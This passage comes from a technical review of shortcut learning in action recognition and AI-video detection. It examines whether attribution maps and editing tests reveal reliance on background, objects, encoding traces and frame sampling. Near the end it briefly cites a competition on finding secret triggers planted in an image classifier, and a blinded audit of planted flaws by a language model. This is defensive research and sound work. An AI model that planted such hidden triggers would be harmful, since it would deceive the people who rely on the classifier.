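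An average below one means that the mask kept no frames in at least one clip. Under the method's formula, frames then replace their neighbours, so some movement may survive even with an empty mask. Freezing, which the paper also proposes, is a cleaner test. It repeats the single most important frame throughout the clip and checks whether the confidence in "wash" stays high. If it does, static information is enough for the prediction. Testing whether the network also uses movement would require changing the movement while keeping the appearance the same.

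Hiding appearance can reveal that a network is able to learn from movement. *Probing Identity-Specific Motion Signatures* (2026) trained networks to identify basketball players from their free throws, then trained and tested them again on shuffled frames. Shuffling reduced accuracy moderately for networks that received ordinary video, and much more for networks that received only silhouettes, without faces or jerseys. The same architectures can evidently learn from ordered movement but depend on it less when a jersey is visible. Because the networks were retrained on shuffled frames, unfamiliarity with such clips can't explain the difference.

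### Traces of encoding and sampling

Detectors of AI-generated video classify clips as real or generated. The two kinds of clip are usually collected in different ways, and those differences can predict the label.

In *Dataset Biases and Shortcut Learning in Motion-Based AI-Generated Video Detection*, Michels, Jorissen and Michiels (2026) audited four detectors that rely on motion. They attribute a substantial part of the reported performance to biases in how the detectors preprocess clips and sample frames. The generated clips in the usual datasets also tend to have less motion between frames than the real ones. On a dataset without this difference, all four detectors performed nearly at random. An existing detector based on frequency patterns kept its accuracy on every dataset they tried.

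One of the sampling biases involves ReStraV, a detector that measures how straight a path the features of successive frames follow. Its sampler repeats frames if a clip runs below 12 frames per second or lasts less than two seconds. If a sampler needs 24 frames from two seconds of video, for example, a clip at 10 frames per second has only 20, so at least four must be repeats. *Where the Real Clips Came From* (Cakiroglu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Michels and colleagues came close to ReStraV's accuracy with a single feature that detects repeated frames. A pixel map can't mark this cue, because a repeated frame looks normal on its own and stands out only because it is identical to the frame before it.

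Cakiroglu and colleagues asked how well a clip's origin predicts its label in four benchmarks. They began with information that a program can read without decoding any picture. Video files store some frames whole and others as changes from neighbouring frames, and the file declares the type of each. A simple classifier that received only the number of frames of each type produced these AUC scores, where 0.5 is chance:

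| Benchmark | As published | Equal length | Re-encoded | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenVidBench | 0.999 | 0.578 | 0.975 | 0.481 |
| AIGVDBench | 0.997 | 0.945 | 0.929 | 0.633 |
| GenVideo with Kinetics-400 | 0.839 | 0.704 | 0.952 | 0.613 |
| DVF | 0.893 | 0.785 | 0.800 | 0.625 |

Re-encoding every clip with the same settings did not remove the leak, and on GenVideo it made the leak worse. The real clips are much longer than the generated ones (a median of 250 frames against 16 in GenVidBench), so the frame-type counts still reveal the class. Even after re-encoding and correcting for length, the encoder chooses frame types according to the content, so the counts can still differ. Forcing the same pattern of frame types on every clip, with a few spare frames at the end, made all the counts equal and brought the score to exactly 0.5.

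Most detectors read decoded pictures and never receive these counts, so the table shows what the files contain, not what detectors use. Cakiroglu and colleagues therefore also tested detectors on re-encoded clips, and ReStraV's score on GenVidBench fell from 0.85 to 0.60. Re-encoding all clips at eight frames per second gives the real ones repeated frames too, so repeats no longer separate the classes. Re-encoding might also have erased genuine traces of generation, but the single-feature result makes the repeats a likely explanation for the drop.

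The same simple classifier, trained on ReStraV's features to tell two collections of real clips apart, scored 0.59. The features therefore separated two sources of real video about as well as they separated real video from generated video. The comparison is only a warning sign, because the two scores come from different tasks.

A more practical test is to run the detectors on real clips from a new source. Cakiroglu and colleagues set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of the real clips in its training benchmark as generated. At those thresholds, four detectors, including one built on ReStraV's features, flagged at least 15% of the clips in at least one other collection of real clips, and in the worst case all of them. Resetting the threshold on real clips from the new source brought the rate back to about 5%, but the detectors then caught fewer generated clips.

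Such cues can come from visual quality as well as file format. *Real Data Lies* reports that real and generated clips in current training sets differ in visual quality, and that testing on real clips similar to those in training hides the resulting shortcut.

### A faithful map that leaves the cause unnamed

A good map may reveal little about a cue of this kind, as a study of still images shows. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) built a detector for AI-generated photographs in product reviews. Their real photographs were WebP files and the generated ones were JPEGs. The detector scored 0.9999 on held-out images, on a scale where 1 is perfect. When they converted the generated test images to WebP, the score dropped to 0.7254, because the detector had mostly learned to tell the two formats apart.

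The researchers first tried converting the generated training images to WebP and retraining the detector. The new detector scored 0.9976 on converted images but caught only 24.7% of generated images in their original format. The review site had compressed the real photographs and the researchers had compressed the generated ones, so the detector could now learn the traces of the researchers' encoder as a new shortcut. Passing both classes through the same final conversion worked much better and raised the score on original files by 0.176 on average.

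The study tested 17 kinds of attribution map by blurring the regions each map marked and comparing the drop in the detector's score with the drop for a random map. On the first repaired detector, no map did better than random on photographs with a small AI edit. That detector called 96 of 100 such photographs real, which left little positive evidence for a map to highlight. On the final detector, 12 maps beat the random one on edited photographs and eight did on fully generated ones. Occlusion was among the best on both kinds of photograph, while no Grad-CAM variant beat the random map on either. The ranking may depend on the use of blur to hide the marked regions, since occlusion also uses blur. On the first repaired detector, replacing blur with a plain average colour reversed the result for one family of maps.

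Passing the blur test shows that the marked region matters to the detector, but not why. Suppose a detector relies on compression traces, and these are strongest in the knitted texture of a sweater. Blurring the sweater removes the traces and lowers the score, so a map that marks the sweater passes. The map is faithful, but someone reading it will probably conclude that the video generator rendered the wool badly. Blurring removes the object, its texture, the generator's traces and the compression traces together, so the loss of any of them could explain the drop.

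Even the final detector is sensitive to compression. When Kuturin and colleagues ran 3,000 images through eight different compression histories, the detector's label for 33.0% of them switched between "real" and "generated" under at least one. The content was the same each time, so these changes must come from the compression. The researchers recommend showing their chosen map to moderators as "a localiser, not an explanation".

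Re-encoding identifies the cause because it changes the compression but leaves the sweater in place. It has to be applied to both classes, as the failed repair shows, and for video it also has to equalise length, frame rate and the pattern of frame types. A detector that still separates the classes afterwards may have learned something about generated video, or it may be using a difference that nobody has thought to equalise.

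## Shortcuts in real action recognition benchmarks

Kinetics and UCF101 have no planted cues, so there is no known shortcut to check an attribution map against. The closest substitute is to edit the clips and see whether the network's prediction changes. If replacing the fairway changes the prediction for a golf swing, an attribution map of the same network should highlight the fairway. Researchers have used such edits to test reliance on scenes, objects and people's appearance, mostly on real video. Very few have compared the results with attribution maps.

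### Swapping the background

Chung, Wu and Russakovsky, in *Enabling Detailed Action Recognition Evaluation Through Video Dataset Augmentation* (2022), built the Human-centric Analysis Toolkit (HAT), which edits clips without any hand labelling. A segmentation network finds the pixels that belong to people, and HAT then makes three kinds of clip:

- Human-only clips keep the person and fill the rest with the average colour of the whole dataset. The average colour of the clip itself could give away a green pitch or a blue pool.
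- Background-only clips remove the person, and an inpainting network fills the hole.
- Action-swap clips paste the person from one clip onto the background-only version of another.

Chung and colleagues tested 74 released networks of 14 designs, all trained on Kinetics-400. The networks kept about 70% of their original accuracy on clips showing only the background, and about 30% on clips showing only the people. These percentages measure how well the networks perform with each part alone, not how much each part contributes to a prediction on the full clip, so it is a coincidence that they add up to 100%.

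The action-swap clips are a conflict test. When the backgrounds were chosen at random, the networks predicted the person's action in 16.8% of clips on average and the background's action in 29.5%. All 74 networks predicted the background's action more often. In the remaining 54% of clips, they predicted neither action, which suggests that the editing also disrupts recognition.

The toolkit includes a partial check on this. It can take the new background from the same class, from a class with similar scenes, or from one with very different scenes, as judged by a scene classifier. These are the results for one of the more accurate networks, SlowFast with a ResNet-101 backbone, which scored 78.1% on the unedited clips:

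| Source of the new background | Names the person's action | Names the background's action |
|---|---|---|
| Same class | 69.6% | same label |
| Class with similar scenes | 29.2% | 29.4% |
| Random class | 18.2% | 33.6% |
| Class with very different scenes | 15.4% | 40.0% |

Clips with a background from the same class went through the same cutting and pasting, and the network still labelled most of them correctly. Rough edges alone therefore can't explain the fall to 18.2%. But a background from the same class is evidence for the right label, so the network might label those clips correctly even if the editing had made the person's action unrecognizable.

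HAT also treats anything a person holds as part of the background, so a drinker's coffee mug or a violinist's violin stays behind when the person is moved to a new scene. When a network names the background's action, it may therefore have recognised either the place or an object that arguably belongs to the action, and the 29.5% figure combines both cases.

Tests on unedited clips give the result some support. The Mimetics dataset has 713 clips of people miming 50 of the Kinetics actions in unrelated surroundings. Networks that more often correctly classify the person's action in swapped clips also tend to do better on Mimetics. However, the Mimetics clips usually lack both the object and the scene associated with the action, so this test can't separate the two cues either.

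Differences between networks were small. TSN, which hardly models time, kept 67.9% of its accuracy on background-only clips when trained on eight frames per clip, and 69.4% when trained on three. Pretraining on a much larger video collection raised one network's accuracy on the person's action from 17.9% to 22.1%, but its background errors also rose, from 31.6% to 32.7%. Chung and colleagues suggest that such pretraining improves image recognition in general, whether the evidence comes from the person or the scene.

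Zhou and colleagues repeated the swap test in 2025 on newer kinds of model. CLIP and SigLIP2 match a single image to a text label, so they received only the middle frame of each clip. Given all 400 Kinetics labels, CLIP predicted the person's action in 4.3% of clips and the action associated with the background in 15.1%. SigLIP2's figures were 4.1% and 20.0%.

InternVL3, a video language model, chose from five answers: the person's action, the background's action and three random actions. The other models took the same test for comparison. Of the clips in which a model chose either the person's action or the background's, the last column gives the share in which it chose the person's.

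| Model | Person's action | Background's action | Person's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2 | 25.5% | 58.9% | 30% |
| CLIP | 29.3% | 53.7% | 35% |
| SlowOnly, an ordinary classifier | 35.8% | 55.4% | 39% |
| InternVL3, 8 billion parameters | 40.3% | 48.8% | 45% |
| InternVL3, 78 billion parameters | 45.7% | 48.4% | 49% |

The larger InternVL3 comes close to an even split, so the scene still strongly affects its answers. Its extra parameters raised its accuracy on the person's action but barely changed its background errors. Giving InternVL3 more frames raised its accuracy and reduced its background errors.

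The wording of the prompt also affects background errors. Telling GPT-4o mini to consider only the person lowered its background errors by 4.75 points compared with a neutral prompt. The best of 20 automatically written prompts lowered them by 9.85 points. The weights and clips stayed the same, so a claim that such a model "has a background bias" is incomplete unless it specifies the prompt.

Individual scenes also differ widely from the averages. When the background came from "presenting weather forecast", CLIP chose that label for 89.1% of clips. When it came from "playing clarinet" or "dancing ballet", CLIP never chose the background's label. Each class supplies only about 42 swapped clips on average, but chance can't plausibly produce a gap this wide. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gap to how distinctive each scene is. The objects people handle may also contribute. CLIP chose "cutting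 pineapple" for 70.4% of clips with that background, one of the highest rates, and the pineapple probably remained in the picture.

### The look of the person

A network that ignores the scene can still recognise cycling from a helmet. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations*, a different group from the one behind the STEP masks, separate these cues with two sets of edited clips. For the first set, SCUBA (static cues in the background), they keep the moving foreground and replace the rest of every frame with one still image b:

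x̂_t = m_t × x_t + (1 − m_t) × b

Here x_t is frame t of the original clip, and the mask m_t is 1 on the foreground and 0 elsewhere. The image b is a photograph of a scene, a computer-generated painting or a pattern of wavy stripes. A network that relies on the original scene should do badly on these clips.

The other set, SCUFO (static cues in the foreground), repeats a single frame of each SCUBA clip. The resulting clips have neither the original scene nor any movement, so a correct label has to come from how the foreground looks. Contrasted accuracy is the share of clips that a network labels correctly in their SCUBA version but incorrectly in their SCUFO version.

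The HMDB51 masks are hand-drawn outlines of people. The UCF101 masks are boxes around people, so they include some of the original scene. The Kinetics-400 masks combine automatic outlines of people with outlines of prominent objects, so a golf club can count as foreground in SCUBA, whereas HAT leaves it in the background.

Li and colleagues checked that the edited clips were still recognisable by asking online workers whether the moving parts showed a given action. By majority vote, the workers confirmed the correct action in 96% of the UCF101 clips, 86% of the HMDB51 clips and 85% of the Kinetics clips. Confirming a suggested label is easier than choosing one of 400, so these figures do not measure how well people would do on the networks' task.

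The table gives results on Kinetics-400, averaged over the three kinds of background. FAME and StillMix are training methods meant to reduce static bias. Li and colleagues report the figures for the three largest models in their supplement.

| Network | Original clips | New background | New background, frozen | Contrasted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSM | 71.1% | 37.4% | 17.2% | 22.8% |
| Swin-T | 74.0% | 41.7% | 18.2% | 25.9% |
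| Swin-T with FAME | 73.8% | 48.8% | 21.3% | 30.0% |
| Swin-T with StillMix | 73.9% | 44.1% | 5.5% | 39.4% |
| VideoMAE | 80.0% | 52.5% | 24.7% | 29.8% |
| X-CLIP | 84.1% | 56.1% | 33.5% | 25.3% |
| UniformerV2 | 88.1% | 69.2% | 44.4% | 27.1% |

Accuracy falls by 19 to 34 points when the background changes. Part of the drop may come from the choice of clips, because the original column covers the whole test set, while the other columns cover only the clips with usable masks. The drop is larger on UCF101, where TSM's accuracy falls from 94.6% to 25.6%.

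The frozen clips show that foreground appearance is often enough. Swin-T labels 18.2% of them correctly, compared with 0.25% for guessing. It labels 15.8% of clips correctly both with and without movement (its accuracy on the moving clips minus its contrasted accuracy), so 38% of its correct labels on the new backgrounds don't require movement. For UniformerV2, the figure is 61%.

UniformerV2 beats plain Swin-T by 14 points on the original clips but by only about one point in contrasted accuracy. It may still have learned much more about movement, because contrasted accuracy doesn't count movement cues that are redundant with static ones. A network that recognises an action equally well from movement and from a single frame is also correct on the frozen clip, so its ability to recognise the movement doesn't raise its score.

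FAME replaces the background of training clips, and it improves Swin-T's performance on new backgrounds. It also improves performance on frozen clips, so some of the improvement probably comes from the model relying more on how the foreground looks, which tests of the background alone would not show.

StillMix trains a separate network on single frames, selects frames that this network classifies confidently, and blends them into other training clips without changing those clips' labels. The main network learns that the still image doesn't predict the label. Its accuracy on frozen clips falls to 5.5%, while its accuracy on the original clips hardly changes. The ordinary benchmark score therefore doesn't show how differently the three versions of Swin-T respond to appearance.

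Some of StillMix's advantage may come from the test resembling its training. StillMix trains the network to disregard motionless images, and a frozen clip is a motionless image. Li and colleagues also used a still distraction in another test, pasting a still figure from one action beside a moving figure from another. Limited to those two labels, Swin-T classified 72.8% of Kinetics clips by the moving figure's action, and 85.5% after training with StillMix. On ARAS, a collection of real clips with unusual scenes, the gain was smaller, from 60.2% to 62.5%.

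### Labels that objects give away

Editing an object out of a clip is difficult when a hand covers part of the object. *Unbiasing through Textual Descriptions* avoids this problem by classifying text instead of video. In its method, UTD, a vision-language model describes eight frames of each clip. A language model then reduces the descriptions to a list of the visible objects, and a text classifier predicts the action from that list. The list has no separate category for scenes, but objects such as a stage or a curtain still give information about the scene.

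The classifier can choose the class name that best fits the list without training on the dataset, which tests whether general knowledge is enough to connect a piano with "playing piano". It can also train on lists from the dataset, which lets it learn patterns specific to that dataset, such as flowers in the background of make-up videos.

| Dataset | Objects, general knowledge | Objects, trained | Verbs, trained | Test clips removed as object-biased |
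|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101 | 63.3% | 80.3% | 73.5% | 73% |
| Kinetics-400 | 45.9% | 60.7% | 42.2% | 55% |
| Something-Something, version 2 | 5.3% | 13.6% | 12.2% | 7% |

On UCF101, a classifier given only a vision-language model's list of objects gets four out of five clips right. This shortcut mostly fails on Something-Something, which was designed to prevent it. People checked 761 of the listed objects and could see 87.6% of them in the frame, while the model had hallucinated about 6%. The model might list a golf club that isn't there because it recognised a golf swing, so the lists may contain a little information about the action.

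*Unbiasing through Textual Descriptions* interprets the gain from training as a sign of correlations specific to the dataset. Some of the gain surely comes from such correlations, but training also teaches the classifier which words the vision-language model uses for ordinary equipment. A better match between "metal bar" and "pull ups" would raise the score without any spurious correlation.

To test video networks as well as the data, the study made debiased test sets by removing every clip that nine versions of the text classifier all labelled correctly from objects. It then tested 30 video models, 24 of them on action classification. One network's score fell from 61.4% on the full Kinetics-400 test set to 36.9% on the debiased one, and another's fell from 85.0% to 71.9%. On Something-Something, the drops were usually two or three points. VideoMAE-family models were the least affected and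 All-in-one models the most.

A drop on the debiased set is weak evidence that a network relies on objects, because the removed clips may be easier overall. Good lighting and a close camera, for example, help a network recognise both the violin and the bowing. The removal also changes the mix of classes. In a version that keeps the original mix, the network that had fallen to 36.9% scores 45.2%, so about a third of its 24.5-point drop came from the change in class mix. Removing equally easy clips at random would be a useful comparison.

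*Why Can't I Open My Drawer?* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about networks. It studies models that predict the verb and the object separately and must recognise verb-object pairs missing from their training data. The training videos might show people opening drawers and closing boxes, but never closing a drawer. If a model has learned to infer the verb from the object, it will label a video of someone closing a drawer as "opening".

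In one experiment, they selected real training clips so that the verb and the object always went together. They then tested a network built on CLIP with pairs that broke the pattern. The network still recognised the objects well, but its accuracy on verbs fell below chance. As in the ten-class example, a score below chance means the cue, here the object, was leading the network to wrong answers. The same happened without CLIP's pretraining.

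This is a planted shortcut in real video, with a behavioural test to confirm it. The network would make a good positive control for attribution methods, although the object and the movement often occupy the same pixels, as they did with the coloured digits.

The evidence from the unmanipulated benchmark is less clear. Sth-com, drawn from Something-Something, has 161 verbs and 248 objects, but only 12.8% of the possible pairs occur. Using CLIP, C2C, a leading method, recognised 63.6% of verbs in familiar pairs and 54.4% in new ones. When it got a new pair wrong, it predicted a training pair 63% of the time by the end of training, up from 53% early on. Random errors would produce training pairs far less often, but some preference for familiar pairs is reasonable, since even a good model would rarely predict an absurd pair such as "folding water".

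C2C's verb features also suggest that it barely distinguished opening from closing. The features for a clip and for the same clip in reverse had a cosine similarity of 0.92, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Ahn and colleagues trained a new version, RCORE, on clips with objects blended in from other videos, and penalised it for giving similar features to forward and reversed clips. Verb accuracy rose to 65.7% on familiar pairs and 59.0% on new ones. The gain was larger on new pairs, as would be expected if C2C had been inferring verbs from objects.

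### Static information that a network encodes

The edits in the previous sections change the input and record the output. Kowal and colleagues looked inside the network instead, using the pairs of restyled and frame-shuffled clips described earlier. Besides classifying single channels, they calculated a score for a whole layer. If S_static and S_dynamic are the average correlations for pairs that share static or dynamic content, the static share is

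exp(S_static) / (exp(S_static) + exp(S_dynamic) + exp(1))

The last term stands for two identical clips, whose correlation is 1. For correlations between 0 and 1, the share lies between about 16% and 42%, so a value of 38% is close to the maximum and doesn't mean that 38% of the channels are static. These are the values for the last layer of the SlowOnly network, which takes few, widely spaced frames, and the FastOnly network, which takes many, closely spaced ones.

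| Training data | SlowOnly: static, dynamic | FastOnly: static, dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-400 | 38.4%, 21.4% | 30.9%, 27.3% |
| Diving48 | 34.0%, 23.1% | 27.3%, 23.8% |
| Something-Something, version 2 | 30.7%, 28.2% | 21.9%, 31.6% |

Only FastOnly trained on Something-Something encodes more dynamic than static information. The result for Diving48 is surprising, because its makers designed it to require long-term movement. To check this result, Kowal and colleagues trained and tested both networks on shuffled frames. Accuracy fell only somewhat on Diving48 and Kinetics but much more on Something-Something. The datasets therefore contain useful static information, and networks can learn from it when the frames are out of order.

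SlowFast illustrates the difference between encoding information and using it. It combines a slow branch with a fast one, and Kowal and colleagues found many dynamic channels in the fast branch. But in tests by Chung and colleagues, SlowFast did only about as well as SlowOnly at recognizing the person's action against a random background. With ResNet-50 backbones, SlowFast predicted the person's action in 18.0% of clips and the action associated with the background in 33.7%, compared with 17.5% and 32.8% for SlowOnly. The comparison is rough because the two studies may have used different trained copies of the networks, but it suggests that the extra dynamic information does little to reduce reliance on the scene.

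### Football broadcasts and annotated evidence

For their football benchmark SoccerLens, released in May 2026, Elsharkawi and colleagues compared attribution maps with annotated evidence in unedited clips. The annotation boxes have three levels. For a throw-in, the primary cues are the players who throw and receive the ball, and a secondary cue is one larger box around both players. Common cues are associated with the event but are not the event itself, such as the ball going out of play or the referee's reaction.

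Two of their measures, energy (the share of attribution inside the boxes) and pointing, are the same as in the READ tests. The other two compute the intersection over union of the attribution map and the boxes. Spatial overlap uses the pixels with attribution above half of the frame's maximum, and temporal overlap uses the frames with average attribution above half of the highest frame's average.

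Each cell gives the score for primary cues alone and then for all three levels:

| Measure | SigLIP | MatchVision | SoccerMaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 16.5%, 22.7% | 26.3%, 39.2% | 24.4%, 37.0% |
| Pointing | 24.7%, 28.0% | 30.3%, 44.3% | 35.6%, 49.8% |
| Spatial overlap | 3.4%, 2.9% | 6.8%, 7.4% | 4.0%, 3.5% |
| Temporal overlap | 19.3%, 28.7% | 11.9%, 15.3% | 8.1%, 15.4% |

MatchVision and SoccerMaster are specialised football models. Elsharkawi and colleagues emphasise that no score reaches 50%, but 50% has no special meaning here. An even map would have an energy equal to the share of the frame that the boxes cover, which the paper doesn't report. MatchVision's 39.2% would show a strong preference for the annotated evidence if the boxes cover 10% of the frame, but no preference if they cover 40%. READ's tests on hands and objects showed why such a baseline matters, since a fixed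 blob in the centre did as well as some attribution methods.

Marking every frame gives a rough baseline for temporal overlap. Since 2,209 of the dataset's 6,000 frames contain an annotated cue, the baseline overlap is about 37% across the dataset, which is higher than any of the three models achieved. A precise map can score below this baseline. For example, if a clip has 11 annotated frames and the map marks only the three decisive ones, the overlap is 3/11, or about 27%.

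This offers another explanation for SigLIP's lead on temporal overlap. SigLIP has no temporal attention, so its attribution may be spread more evenly over the frames. More frames would then pass the threshold, and its score would move towards the 37% that comes from marking every frame. Elsharkawi and colleagues instead argue that the football models have learned to concentrate on frames with broadcast graphics.

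Poor overlap with the boxes has at least three possible causes, and the scores don't distinguish them. One is that the model may rely on a shortcut, such as an on-screen panel. In one throw-in clip, MatchVision's map marked the panel and players who weren't involved. Covering the panel, or replacing it with the panel from a goal clip, would show whether the model uses it.

Alternatively, the map may be wrong. Elsharkawi and colleagues found similar failures in all three models and concluded that the cause can't be specific to one model. However, all the maps come from versions of the same attribution method, so a weakness in that method could also produce similar failures. If hiding the marked region lowers the score no more than hiding a random region of equal size, the map is wrong.

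The annotation may also be incomplete or inconsistent. The panel counts as a common cue for corners, substitutions, injuries and all three kinds of card, but not for throw-ins. A map that marks only the panel would therefore count as well grounded, at the loosest level, in a clip of a corner but as a failure in a clip of a throw-in. For penalties, Elsharkawi and colleagues count it as a failure when SoccerMaster's map marks a running player instead of the kicker. But players run into the area after a penalty kick, so the running may be legitimate evidence that no annotator drew a box around.

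SigLIP's pointing score is 30.6% for primary and secondary cues together, but 28.0% when common cues are added. Extra boxes can't turn a hit into a miss, so the two averages probably cover different frames. Subtracting one column from the other therefore doesn't give the share of attribution on common cues, which would include most of the annotated broadcast graphics.

The benchmark has 24 clips of goals but only seven of throw-ins and three of straight red cards, so it supports only limited conclusions about individual event types.

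### Maps and edits on the same network

Chung and colleagues come closest to comparing attribution maps with edited clips. They computed Grad-CAM maps for a TSN network and counted, for each Kinetics class, how often the map's peak fell on the person. They compared this pointing score with how often the same network predicted the person's action in swapped clips. The two measures were not strongly correlated across classes, so the maps and the edits would rank the classes differently.

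The pointing score mostly followed the size of the person. Its correlation with the share of the frame the person fills was 0.90, compared with 0.41 for accuracy on swapped clips. Even a useless map would show this pattern, because a randomly placed peak would hit a person who fills 10% of the frame 10% of the time and one who fills 40% of the frame 40% of the time. Chung and colleagues reasonably conclude that their swap test is the better measure of background bias.

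Their result doesn't prove that the Grad-CAM maps were wrong, because a large person may supply more of the evidence. The two scores also measure different things. A map can correctly mark a swimmer because the network recognises the swimsuit, but the network may still base its prediction on the scene when the swimmer appears in a kitchen.

Li and colleagues also show Grad-CAM maps in their supplement for a few UCF101 clips and two versions of TSM. In a clip of someone juggling, the map for ordinary TSM highlights grass and trees, while the map for TSM trained with StillMix highlights the moving hands. This agrees with the results on clips edited to have new backgrounds, where StillMix raised TSM's accuracy from 25.6% to 37.2%. But Li and colleagues don't score the maps or explain how they chose the clips, so the maps only illustrate a result that the edited clips had already established.

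The maps alone could not have established this. At best, they suggest that one network relies less on the background than the other. The frozen clips can separate movement from the foreground's appearance, but the maps can't because, as Li and colleagues point out, movement and appearance occupy the same pixels.

No published study appears to have checked, clip by clip, whether attribution maps predict the effect of editing real action recognition clips. Such a study could measure the share of attribution on each clip's background, then replace the background and record the drop in the logit for the correct class. If the maps are faithful, clips with a larger share of attribution on the background should tend to have larger drops, even among clips whose backgrounds cover the same area. Replacing the background with one from another clip of the same class would show how much of the drop comes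 from the editing itself.

Attribution methods can be tested on two versions of SlowOnly that Zhou and colleagues trained on 50 Kinetics classes, one with ordinary clips and one with extra clips that put people in front of unrelated scenes. The extra clips lowered background errors from 23.4% to 14.4% and raised accuracy on the person's action from 9.6% to 14.7%. Neither version is a clean control, but both take the whole clip as input and they differ in how much they rely on the scene. A useful attribution method should give the background a smaller share of the attribution in the version trained with the extra clips.

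## What a test on planted cues proves about a real benchmark

Without a clip-by-clip comparison of maps and edits on a real benchmark, anyone who claims that a map exposes a shortcut in a Kinetics classifier has to rely on tests with planted cues, mostly in still images. The inference has five premises:

1. The method marks the cue in models known to use it.
2. The method stays silent in models known not to use it.
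3. The real cue resembles the planted one in visibility, extent and strength.
4. The real model resembles the control models.
5. The method marks a cue on the benchmark.

Therefore, the benchmark model probably uses that cue.

Control models provide evidence of how often the attribution method marks cues that a model uses and cues that it doesn't, and the auditor can see directly whether the method marks a cue in the real benchmark. But the inference from a mark to the benchmark model's use of the cue also assumes that the real cue and model resemble the planted cue and the control models. Researchers seldom test this assumption, and most objections to the inference concern it.

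### The probabilities, with invented numbers

Let π be the probability that the model uses the cue before anyone looks at a map, h the method's hit rate and f its false-alarm rate. Bayes' rule gives

P(uses cue | alarm) = πh / (πh + (1 − π)f)

P(uses cue | silence) = π(1 − h) / (π(1 − h) + (1 − π)(1 − f))

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose π is 0.3, h is 0.8 and f is 0.2. Of 1,000 models, 300 use the cue, and the method raises an alarm for 240 of them. It also raises an alarm for 140 of the 700 models that ignore the cue. Of the 380 alarms, 240 (63%) are correct. Of the 620 models without an alarm, 60 (10%) use the cue.

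Now suppose that natural cues are harder to find than planted ones, and the hit rate on them is only 0.4.

| Probability that the model uses the cue | Hit rate 0.8 | Hit rate 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Before looking at a map | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| After an alarm | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| After silence | 0.10 | 0.24 |

At the lower hit rate of 0.4, an alarm is still some evidence that the classifier relies on a shortcut, but the absence of an alarm is only very weak evidence that it doesn't. If the false-alarm rate also rose to 0.4, neither result would change the probability of a shortcut.

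An auditor who had no reason to suspect a cue until the map pointed to it should use a starting probability much lower than 0.3. With the original rates, an alarm raises a starting probability of 0.05 to only 0.17.

An editing test usually provides stronger evidence than the map. Suppose it detects 90% of used cues and falsely flags 5% of unused ones, and that its errors are independent of the map's. After an alarm from the map, a positive editing result raises the probability from 0.63 to 0.97, and a negative result lowers it to 0.15. A positive editing result alone would raise the probability from 0.30 to 0.89. The map therefore adds little after an editing test, and its main use is to suggest which cue to edit.

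### Why silence needs more

The matching argument goes from a map that marks nothing suspicious to the conclusion that the model has no shortcut. It also assumes that the real case resembles the planted one, and it needs several further premises:

- The method detects nearly every cue that a model uses, including weak cues and backups that matter only when the true cue is unclear.
- The clips that the auditor examined contain the cue.
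- The cue has a place in the frame, unlike the order of frames or the traces of an encoder.
- The regions that the map does mark supply legitimate evidence.

A finding of "no shortcut" has to hold for every cue, whereas an alarm concerns only one. Suppose an auditor checks five independent cues, each with the invented probabilities above, and the map flags none of them. The chance that the model uses none of the five is about 60% (0.90⁵) at the higher hit rate and about 25% (0.76⁵) at the lower one. Neither figure accounts for cues that the auditor never considered.

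### Planted cues are easier to find

Medical researchers call a similar problem spectrum bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that studies which recruit patients and healthy controls separately tend to get very ill patients and very healthy controls, which makes the test seem better than it is at identifying both ill and healthy people. The article cites a review of 184 diagnostic studies, in which studies with this design overestimated performance threefold compared with those that recruited everyone from one population.

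Most planted-cue tests select models that rely heavily on the cue. Adebayo and colleagues, for example, set thresholds that exclude models that rely on a cue only partly, as a classifier trained on Kinetics may well do.

The best way to make a planted-cue test more informative about a real benchmark is to plant cues at several strengths and report a hit rate for each, as graded tests with watermarks and colour blocks did in part for images. Experimenters can also edit the cue into the benchmark's own clips, so that the attribution method has to find it among the same crowds and camera cuts as a natural cue. If they suspect that a classifier recognises golf by the fairway, they could put one particular lawn behind most clips of an unrelated action. The lawn would match the fairway in extent far better than a coloured square would.

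Graded tests narrow the gap, but the auditor still has to know where the real cue falls on the scale. The auditor can use the data alone to measure how well the cue predicts the label. But measuring how strongly the audited model depends on the cue requires editing it and recording the change in the logit, which already reveals the dependence that the attribution map was meant to detect. Graded tests are therefore most useful for screening, when there are too many clips or candidate cues to edit them all.

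The objection is also weaker when a method fails, because a method that misses a bright square in a fixed corner is unlikely to find a subtle cue in a moving scene. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), which asked entrants to find secret triggers planted in an image classifier, defends such triggers as a basic sanity check but concedes that real faults may not resemble them. Even this check is hard to pass. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) concludes from earlier evaluations that attribution tools often struggle to beat trivial baselines.

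### The researcher knows where to look

Experimenters who know the planted cue can choose the method, threshold or example clips that show it best. The published hit rate may therefore overstate how often the method would find an unknown cue, even if the planted cues are realistic.

Blinding is the natural remedy. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) used it for models that predict stroke outcomes from patient records. The researchers trained eight models and made three copies of each, giving each copy one planted flaw: a subgroup whose risk it underestimated, a risk factor with its effect reversed, or an implausible step in risk. GPT-6 Astra, a language model, audited all 32 models three times by querying their predictions, without being told which had flaws. The researchers had fixed the judging rules before the first run.

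The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The three misses were all on the model with the smallest of the reversed effects. But the auditor also listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on the clean models. If any listed problem counted as an alarm, the false-alarm rate would be 88%, and an alarm would raise the probability of a flaw from 0.3 to only about 0.32.

Some of those reports were accurate, because a clean model was free only of planted flaws and could still have learned irregularities from the patient data. A video network that serves as a negative control for a coloured square may likewise rely on natural shortcuts, and a map that marks one of them is not a false alarm.

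The blinding was also incomplete, since the prompt named the three kinds of problem to look for. The flaws were large, too. The trial shows how to run a blinded test, but its hit rate doesn't transfer to attribution maps because the auditor didn't use them.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies to Adebayo and colleagues. It argues that some explanation methods may reveal an unknown cue, and evaluates them by comparing their output for models with and without the spurious correlation. That makes sense for ranking methods, but an auditor often has only one network and so can't make the comparison.

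### The control models may be the wrong kind

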